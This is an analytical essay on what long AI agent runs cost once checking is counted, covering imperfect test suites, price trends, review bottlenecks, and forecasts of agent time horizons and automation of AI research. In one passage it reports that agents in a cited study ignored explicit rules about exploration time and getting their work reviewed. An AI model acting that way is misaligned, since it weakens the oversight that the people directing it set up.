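The hourly price is a poor guide to what the user gets for it. Cole and colleagues ran fourteen models on the same engineering tasks. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about 25 cents an hour and GPT-6 Astra about $25. Astra scored 44.2% at $235 per attempt, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 41.2% at $52 and Grok 4.7 scored only 7% at $146. These figures leave out the cost of hardware. Seven of the 26 tasks give the agent a powerful graphics processor for the whole run, and someone has to pay for it even while the agent waits.

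An agent's hourly cost varies partly with how it spends the hour. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of programming runs at Kimi K3's list prices. At low reasoning effort, the text the agent wrote made up 3.6% of its tokens but 54% of its cost. An agent that spends most of the hour waiting for tests, or rereading text the provider has already stored, therefore costs little per hour.

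Every long run that clearly succeeded had a program that could reject a wrong answer. Those programs differ in how much they cover. Lean checks a proof for every case, while Bun's million checks missed 19 faults. For the research papers, the agents had no comparable check they could run themselves.

The human times are much weaker evidence. Only the Olympiad has a time limit that people worked under, and the figures for gotree and Bun are guesses. Several rows also cover only a single success and exclude the failed runs that a user might have to pay for first.

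### What an accepted result costs

Suppose a run costs c, checking its result costs v, and the result is good with probability p. A user starts new runs until she gets a good one. She pays c + v for the first attempt, and with probability 1 − p she has to start again from nothing. Her expected total cost E is therefore

E = (c + v) + (1 − p)E

and solving for E gives

E = (c + v) / p

Suppose each attempt costs c = $250, about what the gotree run cost, and has a probability p of being accepted, here an invented 0.3. An accepted result then costs $833 on average if checking is free, and $2,167 if an engineer paid $100 an hour spends four hours checking each attempt. At that rate, the agent saves money only on tasks that would take the engineer more than about eight hours if checking is free, or nearly 22 hours if she has to check each attempt.

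Cheaper tokens help less when checking is expensive. Even if the run were free, the user would still pay $1,333 for checking, because she has to check the failures too. A higher chance of success reduces both the computing cost and the checking cost.

For the same reason, expensive checking makes longer runs more attractive. Suppose the user could double the length of each run, raising its cost from $250 to $500. If checking is free, the longer run is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success from 30% to more than 60%. If checking costs $400, the total cost of an attempt rises from $650 to $900, and the longer run breaks even at a chance of just under 42%.

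How much extra effort raises p depends on the task. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, an agent given only the original bug report for one programming task solved it 47% of the time at low reasoning effort and 99% of the time at high effort. The higher effort was therefore worth paying for if it less than about doubled the cost of running and checking. But a clearer description of the task worked just as well, with a success rate of 99.6% across ten structured versions. On most of the study's five tasks, the agent nearly always succeeded at any effort level, so more reasoning could raise the cost but barely improve the success rate.

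### Several runs at once

A user in a hurry can start four runs together. If each has an independent 30% chance, at least one succeeds with probability

1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76

She pays $1,000 for the four runs even if the first would have been enough. If an engineer checks the results one by one and stops at the first good one, an accepted result costs about $2,650 on average, including the batches in which all four runs fail. That is about $480 more than doing one run at a time, but she waits for one batch, or sometimes a second, instead of an average of 3.3 runs in a row.

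The 76% assumes that the runs are independent, and they often aren't. METR's GPT-5 agent always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success on half of a company's tasks and no chance on the rest, so its average is still 30%. Four runs would then produce at least one success on only 49% of tasks. The chance that a task is one of the impossible ones is 71% after one failure, 86% after two and 94% after three. A user who sees two or three failures should therefore change the instructions, the tools or the model before she pays for another run.

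### A checker that accepts bad work

The formula also assumes that the checker never accepts a bad result. Suppose instead that a free test suite passes every good result and one bad result in five. Of 100 runs, 30 are good, and 14 of the 70 bad ones also pass. The user has spent $25,000 on 44 accepted results, or $568 each. That is less than the $833 each she would pay with a perfect test, but nearly a third of the accepted results are bad.

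More runs don't reduce the share of accepted results that are bad. That share is larger on harder tasks, where she needs the most runs. If only 5% of runs are good, the same tests accept 5 good results and 19 bad ones out of 100.

If f is the chance that a bad result passes and d is the damage when someone uses it, the cost of a good result becomes

(c + v + (1 − p) × f × d) / p

If the tests are free and each bad result that passes them does $5,000 of damage, a good result costs about $3,170. Suppose the engineer also checks each of the 44 results that passed, for $400 apiece. If she catches all 14 bad ones, a good result costs $1,420, and her check saves money whenever a bad result would do more than about $1,260 of damage. The tests are still useful, because without them she would have to check all 100 runs, at $2,167 per good result.

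An imperfect check loses more of the possible gain in some fields than in others. When Cole and colleagues used the provided cases to choose among eight attempts, they captured about a third of the possible gain over picking one at random in software, 48% in scientific computing, and 71% in physical engineering and machine learning.

Choosing between attempts worked worst on tasks where the provided cases most overstated how good the solutions were. Across 21 tasks, the rank correlation between the size of that overstatement and the share of the gain captured was −0.81. In one task, the agent had to recognise faulty bearings on machines it had no data from. Every attempt scored perfectly on the provided data, so the scores gave no basis for choosing between them, and running more attempts could not have helped.

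### Are agents getting cheaper?

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether the best agents were becoming too expensive to use. He took the cost of a task at the limit of a model's ability and divided it by the hours a person would need, whereas the table uses machine hours.

Ord used a METR chart showing how each model's time horizon grows with spending. Each model has a point where its cost per human-equivalent hour is lowest, beyond which longer tasks cost disproportionately more. That lowest cost ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, while a human software engineer cost about $120 an hour.

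The models were much more expensive on tasks nearer their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 per human hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. That is roughly $10 and $240 per task, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 per human hour. Half of the attempts fail at that length, so each success costs twice that on average, even if checking is free.

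Ord concluded that part of the growth in time horizons comes from spending that can't continue, and that practical use will fall further behind what is possible. He calls this moderate evidence. The chart has few models, and METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of an older one, so their true costs may be several times lower.

The same division gives very different figures for the coding cases of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that gotree would take a human 2 to 17 weeks, which puts the agent's cost between 37 cents and $3.14 per human hour. Sumner's guess at the human time for the Bun port puts its cost at about $27.50 per human hour. These figures show that a very long task need not cost more than the equivalent human labour, but they don't refute Ord, because both projects had excellent tests and the human times are uncertain.

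An AI system can also cost more to run because it is doing a larger task, just as a person charges more for a week's work than for an hour's. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, separates this from spending more on the same task. Redwood Research thinks most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable spending.

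Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), a reply to a related essay by Ord, raises the different objection that Ord's comparison included only models that were among the best when they came out, so it couldn't show how quickly the same ability becomes cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost fell to about a third in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

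Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two. Epoch AI adds that the decline may slow, and that small models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined old price lists with the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks. For the best-value models, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year, while the price of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Buyers can therefore get last year's results for much less, but they may pay more if they always want the best available.

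Some of the progress went along with higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores improved only about half as fast at constant cost. The effect was much smaller on mathematics and on fixing software, though the software data cover only 19 models.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, a broader but less conclusive study of the market, Zhu (2026) adjusted the list prices of hundreds of models for ability. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, entirely because better models entered the market at similar prices. Existing models became only about 7% cheaper a year. A company that stays with the same model gets almost none of the saving, and one that switches has to test the new model on its own work.

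The price of a completed task may have moved differently, because newer models can use more tokens per task. Zhu withdrew an earlier result on this because the data are consistent with either a rise or a fall. He had only one measurement of token counts, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. His data also cover too few of the cheapest models to test the estimate by Emberson and Roodman at Epoch AI that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

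A shortage of chips could interrupt the decline in prices. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* forecasts that scarce computing power will raise the price of the most advanced models if current trends continue. The increase would affect agents most, because their long conversations need a lot of memory.

Even under the fastest estimate, much of the cost would remain. If the price of the $250 run fell thirteenfold, to $19, an accepted result with four hours of checking would cost about $1,400 instead of $2,167. A 92% cut in the price of the run would therefore reduce the cost of an accepted result by only 36%.

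### When agents produce more than people can check

Reviewers' time, as well as money, limits how many results can be checked. An engineer who spends 30 hours a week on checking, at four hours per result, can check seven or eight. If 30% are good, she accepts about two a week, even if the agents produce hundreds. If tests first remove four fifths of the bad results, she can accept about five.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that a colleague can review before it is merged into the program.

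The company reached the goal after ten months. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. He and colleagues attribute a rise of roughly 50% to the AI tools, but they are less certain of its exact size because developers chose when to start using the tools. The typical code change also became larger, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

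| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that a person approved without comment stayed at about half. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than similar changes by the same developers.

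Less human review did not cause an obvious collapse in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by more repairs. But these counts can miss security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. He and colleagues also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects.

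Monthly spending on Claude Code, one of the tools, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure works out to about $19 per pull request, the same as roughly twelve minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. A careful review that takes longer than that costs more than the tokens.

AI reviewers take over some of this work but also create new work. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers checked whether the AI's comments on the changes they reviewed were valid. The study found no sign that AI reviews remove the difficulty of handling so many changes.

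People also tend to review AI-written code less often in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects by 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few very active contributors may account for most of it.

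In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how much of the extra code reached users by comparing more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, the number of saved code changes rose by 180%, the number of projects that developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%.

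They explain the difference with a model in which each stage of production needs both the output of the stage before and human effort. The two replace each other poorly, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For a single stage in which both count equally (an assumption made here for simplicity), that gives

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work that AI speeds up, H is human effort, and both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. If A grows without limit, output rises by only 26%. Almost all further improvement has to come from people having more time, or from agents taking over some of what H stands for.

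Releases of new apps rose on most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where an agent's work can also be valuable.

### What a deadline is worth

Suppose a run costs $250, lasts five hours and has a 30% chance of success. The model spends four of those hours writing and one waiting for tests. A service that writes 2.5 times as fast for twice the price would finish the run in 2 hours and 36 minutes and cost $500.

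Suppose a payment system has failed and the company loses $500 a minute. A specialist could restore it in eight hours. At standard speed, a successful run would end the outage three hours earlier and save $90,000. With a 30% chance of success, the average saving would be $27,000. The faster run would save $162,000 if it succeeded, or $48,600 on average. Four fast runs at once would cost $2,000 and save about $123,000 on average, if each run's chance of success is independent of the others and the tests identify a good repair immediately.

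With so much at stake, the length of the run matters far more than the price of tokens. If the specialist needed only two hours, even the fast run would finish too late to be useful. And if a bad repair passed the tests, the company could lose more in the next hour than it spent on all four runs.

Suppose the company instead needs the same run to move its customer records to a new database by the end of next quarter. Finishing two or three hours earlier has no value, so the company should pay the standard price and start one run at a time, stopping at the first good result. If it starts one run a night for ten nights, the chance that all ten fail is 3%, again assuming the runs are independent.

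If prices fall by a factor of five to ten a year, waiting two months would save the company $60 to $80 per run. That is too little to justify using up most of the quarter when each check costs $400. The engineer's schedule matters more. If she can check the migrated records only on Fridays, a run that finishes on Tuesday is worth no more than one that finishes on Thursday night.

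## What long runs on checkable software imply for forecasts

An agent that can check its own work doesn't have to wait until an engineer is free, so how much agents will do over the next few years depends partly on how much work they can check themselves. Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, April 2026) addresses this question. After several very large programming projects had gone better than he expected, Greenblatt nearly doubled his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

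### Who can check the result

Greenblatt's argument is mainly about software tasks where the agent can easily test its own work, often and at little cost. He expects the most from those that need few ideas that aren't already on the internet. For some other tasks, only the developer has a grader that can score the result, and for the rest nobody has a good check. The table adds examples from the benchmarks and Greenblatt's own tests.

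| Kind of task | Who can check it cheaply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable software, few new ideas | the agent | rebuilding gotree from a working copy |
| Checkable software, new ideas needed | the agent | improving something that experts have already optimised |
| Checkable only with the developer's grader | the developer | designing the OWE-Bench aircraft, whose simulator the agent couldn't run |
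| Hard to check | nobody | choosing a research question |

Greenblatt thinks performance drops much more when the agent can't check its own work than it drops further when the developer can't check it either. The two benchmarks on rebuilding programs fit this, since Claude Opus 4.7 did far better on the one where it could run most of the tests, although it also had a much larger budget on that one.

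### Why checking lengthens a run

The agent first writes a set of tests, then works for a long time to pass them, fixing whatever fails. Several agents can write tests separately, or add to them during the project, so that one bad test doesn't ruin the result. A poor decision delays the project but rarely makes it fail. Checks that are easy to run also help in developing the model, because a developer can use them to reward good results in training and to see whether a change to the model has helped.

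Greenblatt argues that on such tasks the 50% time horizon, the human time of tasks that a model completes half the time, is already growing faster than exponentially. A simple model shows why this could happen. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake once in every m hours of human work, on average. It notices and repairs a share r of these mistakes, and the project fails if it misses one. Its 50% horizon is then

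h = ln 2 × m / (1 − r)

An agent that makes a mistake every 10 hours and catches 90% of them has a horizon of 69 hours. The horizon is 139 hours if it catches 95%, and 277 hours if it catches 97.5%. The first doubling takes a rise of five percentage points in the catch rate, and the second takes only two and a half. An agent that caught every mistake could work on a project of any length.

But halving the missed mistakes may be just as hard each time, in which case the horizon would grow only exponentially. The model also assumes that the agent's tests can reveal every serious mistake, but even Bun's tests did not reveal them all.

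### From months to decades

Greenblatt estimated that on 1 March 2026, the best public models had a 50% horizon of between one month and several years on checkable software that needs few new ideas. That was about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, and he thought a factor of well over 100 was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about four. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, and 20 times that is 240 hours, or six working weeks, near the bottom of his range.

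A difference this large between kinds of task isn't unusual. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen than on its software tasks, partly because models see poorly.

The estimate assumes a good scaffold and a budget for tokens and experiments roughly equal to the cost of a person doing the same work. In a later discussion, Greenblatt gave a range of 1% to 100% of the human cost, depending on the task. If an engineer costs $100 an hour and would take as long as Epoch AI estimates, the gotree run cost 0.4% to 3% as much as a person would.

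Part of Greenblatt's evidence comes from his own tests, in which he set agents to work on two pieces of software that he thought would each take a person 3 to 30 years. He judged that the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result beat a commercial program in some respects but had bugs and lacked features. The other looked likely to end up mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type. He spent an hour or two writing instructions, and later had to remind the agents of their priorities and tell them to keep going.

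He doesn't name the two programs, so nobody else can check these estimates. Time horizons also measure task completion, and a few months of progress on a task that takes years doesn't complete it.

He forecast that at the end of 2026, the 50% horizon on reasonably difficult tasks of this kind would be years to decades. He also raised his chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. In a footnote, he gave a 30% chance that a leading AI company would by then do better to dismiss all its researchers and programmers than to go back to the AI of 2020. He gave perhaps 26% to full automation, where dismissing them would slow progress by only about 5%.

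These estimates have both risen and fallen. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt recalled starting that year at around 25% for full automation by the start of 2029, before deciding that very short timelines were roughly half as likely as he had thought. The 2026 update therefore returned him to about where he had been fifteen months earlier. He calls his guesses unstable and says they shifted again in the week before he published.

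### Half of all tasks, or nine in ten

Greenblatt expected the horizon at 90% success to be hours or days rather than months. The simple model of missed mistakes can't produce such a large difference between the 50% and 90% horizons, because its 90% horizon is always about 15% of its 50% horizon. A 50% horizon of five years would come with a 90% horizon of nine months.

The difference is larger because the agent can do some tasks and not others, almost regardless of length. Suppose it has a 50% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, and a 90% horizon of two days. On the kind of curve METR fits, it would still fail about a quarter of five-week tasks and succeed on about a quarter of ten-year tasks. A company that knew how long a project would take a person would then know rather little about whether to give it to an agent.

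METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's set of paid programming jobs, a job's price had no correlation with a model's success rate. Price should roughly reflect the hours of work, so the length of a job may have mattered little there.

### What had happened by December 2026

No published test measures the horizon that Greenblatt forecast. Such a test would need projects that each take a person years, and nobody is likely to pay engineers to complete them just to record the time.

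The indirect evidence makes the bottom of his range plausible. In November, the best models were reportedly finishing METR tasks that take people about one working week. If the gap between those tasks and checkable software were still twentyfold, as in March, the horizon on checkable software would be 800 hours, or about five months of work. A one-year horizon would require a gap of 50 times, and a ten-year horizon 500 times, so the forecast holds only if the gap has widened since March. It should have widened if Greenblatt's argument about error recovery is right.

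The Bun port, an estimated three years of human work, is a single success and needed close supervision. Horizons of decades remain an extrapolation.

His caution about 90% success has better support. Some programs in OWE-Bench and *SpecBench* passed the visible checks but failed the hidden ones.

Even the measured horizon is hard to predict. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reviewed her own forecast in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). In January, her median forecast for the end of 2026 was a horizon of 24 hours on METR's tasks, with an 80th percentile of about 40. After Opus 4.6 came out in February, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. The working-week horizon reported in November is at the top of her January range and well below her revised guess, although METR had changed its set of tasks by then.

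### Many short tasks in a row

A commenter on Greenblatt's post questioned whether these projects are long in the relevant sense. Someone new to a half-finished rebuild can fix one failing test, as the MirrorCode agents do, and use the other tests to check that nothing else broke. A large team could finish the project this way even if each person stayed for only a few days. The commenter expected such a team to make many mistakes in untested parts and to leave code that is hard to maintain, and the agents' programs have roughly the same faults.

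Suppose a 2,000-hour project consists of 250 separate eight-hour fixes, and an agent gets each fix right half the time. With reliable tests, it can retry the failed fixes until they work, and it finishes the project after about 500 attempts. It has then done a year of human work without ever needing to do more than a day's work correctly in one attempt. Without tests, it would have to get all 250 fixes right the first time, which would practically never happen.

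A commenter thought that for the very long tasks Greenblatt cited, being easy to divide mattered more than the training that checkable tasks make possible. If so, the long runs are weak evidence about projects that nobody can divide, and further training on checkable software may not help much with those projects.

Greenblatt accepted that, on this way of counting, the horizon might be only a few days. He proposed a more exact version that compares the AI with a team whose members each leave after a week, with the team allowed up to about 100 times the normal hours. But he thought an AI matching such a team might speed up AI research a lot, whereas an ordinary one-week horizon would matter much less. He also expected AI to become unusually good at handovers, because a new copy can take in written notes much faster than a person.

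The commenter agreed that the effects could be large, but expected them mostly in work that divides easily and resembles what the models trained on, with people staying closely involved for longer. Even so, the commenter saw the new results as evidence for faster progress, and thought a more conservative extrapolation would still have AI outperforming people on all computer-based projects within two to four years.

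Cotra makes the argument more generally. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but most projects that take years already consist of smaller pieces. An agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on any such project. One of her colleagues therefore suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team instead of one person.

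Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. Rebuilding or translating an existing program avoids most of that planning, since the original already has a design. The objection is therefore strongest for gotree and Bun and weaker for new software, such as Cursor's browser, where an unsuitable early design held the agents back.

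### How much of AI research is checkable

Greenblatt concedes that only a small part of today's AI research is both easy to check and doable with few new ideas. His examples include writing a fast version of a precisely described experiment, building well-specified internal tools, and testing prompts or scaffolds against a cheap benchmark. Most other research needs either expensive experiments or judgment about what to try and what the results mean. Even speeding up a full-size training run is hard to check, because only another expensive run can show whether the change works.

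He is unsure about writing tasks for training other models, which AutoDataBench could grade only with the help of a model as judge.

He therefore expected excellent performance on checkable software to bring only a moderate speed-up, after which the rest of the work would limit AI companies' progress. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes a share f of the work instantaneous, research runs 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. If f is 20%, that is 1.25 times as fast.

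Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that most AI research is routine engineering, such as scaling things up, debugging and adjusting settings. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026), he gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to train a more powerful successor with no human involved. That is more than double the chance Greenblatt gives for a similar milestone.

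Clark points to an internal Anthropic test in which models speed up the training of a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. But a program can measure training speed easily and exactly, so Greenblatt could accept the result without changing his view of the rest of AI research.

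Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* similarly assumes that much of the work reduces to software engineering. Even where that is true, the software may be the easy part to check. It is easier for an agent to confirm that an experiment's code runs than to confirm that the experiment was worth running.

METR has since spent 11 weeks investigating the speed-up inside Anthropic, using the company's internal data. It concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors). Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according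 to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

In the simple formula, Greenblatt's expectation corresponds to AI taking over 13% to 23% of the work. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it makes research 1.8 times as fast, which corresponds to AI taking over 44% of the work. In that case, either more of the research is checkable than he thought, or agents also help a good deal with the part that can't be checked.

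But Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public version, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. METR also relied heavily on test scores to measure progress. The tests cover work that is easy to measure, where both sides would expect the fastest gains.

Several forecasters nevertheless shortened their timelines. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it already has mathematics. The same objection applies to the comparison with mathematics, because no tool can check an experimental plan the way Lean checks a proof.

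### Whether judgment will catch up

Greenblatt agrees with his critics that models' judgment is improving much more slowly than their ability to act on their own. He suspects judgment depends mostly on pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. He thinks pretraining advances perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole, and that judgment learned in one field doesn't carry over well to others.

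In his own tests, agents using the same setup that produced months of work on the two programs made only between a few days' and a little over a week's progress on an AI research task. They had trouble finding good ideas and choosing between them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. The agents in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* had similar trouble and also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how often to get their work reviewed.

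Greenblatt thinks agents could speed up research considerably without good judgment. He reasons that much progress in AI comes from fairly ordinary ideas, so very fast engineers with mediocre judgment would be valuable as long as people supplied the direction. In his own safety research, he often made up for agents' poor choices by having them do a project more thoroughly, including a lot of low-value work.

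That is affordable only when each experiment is cheap. To get more out of expensive computing power than the best human researchers do, agents would need judgment at least as good as theirs. Greenblatt thinks this is at least several years away at the current rate of progress.

Another commenter suggested that even very fast engineers might change the long-run timetable little, because AI may mostly speed up discoveries that the available computing power already allows. On this view, an advance that people would have made in 2029 might come in 2028, but one they would have made in 2035 would come hardly any sooner.

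### Tests that would settle more of this

Greenblatt and the first commenter disagree mainly about how much of the agents' success comes from the ease of dividing the work. An organisation such as Epoch AI could test this by hiring engineers to rebuild gotree in relay, each working for one day and leaving notes for the next. If the relay took twice as long as Epoch AI estimates for one engineer, it would cost $16,000 to $136,000 at $100 an hour, less than Epoch AI's repeated attempts at the Erdős problems. Success would suggest that rebuilding gotree doesn't require anyone to build up more than a day's understanding of the project. If the engineers failed, the agent's 14-hour run would be more impressive than the commenter allows. Either result would also give a better idea than a guess does of how long the work takes people.

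Testing the opposite case requires long tasks that nobody can split into parts. Cotra suggests that a mathematician's year of work on one hard conjecture might be a real year-long task. GPT-6 Astra's few solutions to Erdős problems may therefore be the closest thing to evidence so far, although nobody knows how long people would have needed to solve them.

Budgets matter in both tests because Greenblatt's range of 1% to 100% of the human cost allows a hundredfold difference in spending. Researchers could give agents 1%, 10% and 100% of the human cost of the same tasks and report the success rate at each level. If long runs work because the results are easy to check, success should keep rising with the budget on checkable software and level off much earlier on research.

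Testing whether an agent succeeds 90% of the time takes more tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would complete at least nine out of ten year-long projects only about 1% of the time, so such a result would be strong evidence that Greenblatt's estimate for 90% was too low. It wouldn't establish a true rate of 90%, because an agent with a true rate of 80% would do as well in 38% of such tests.
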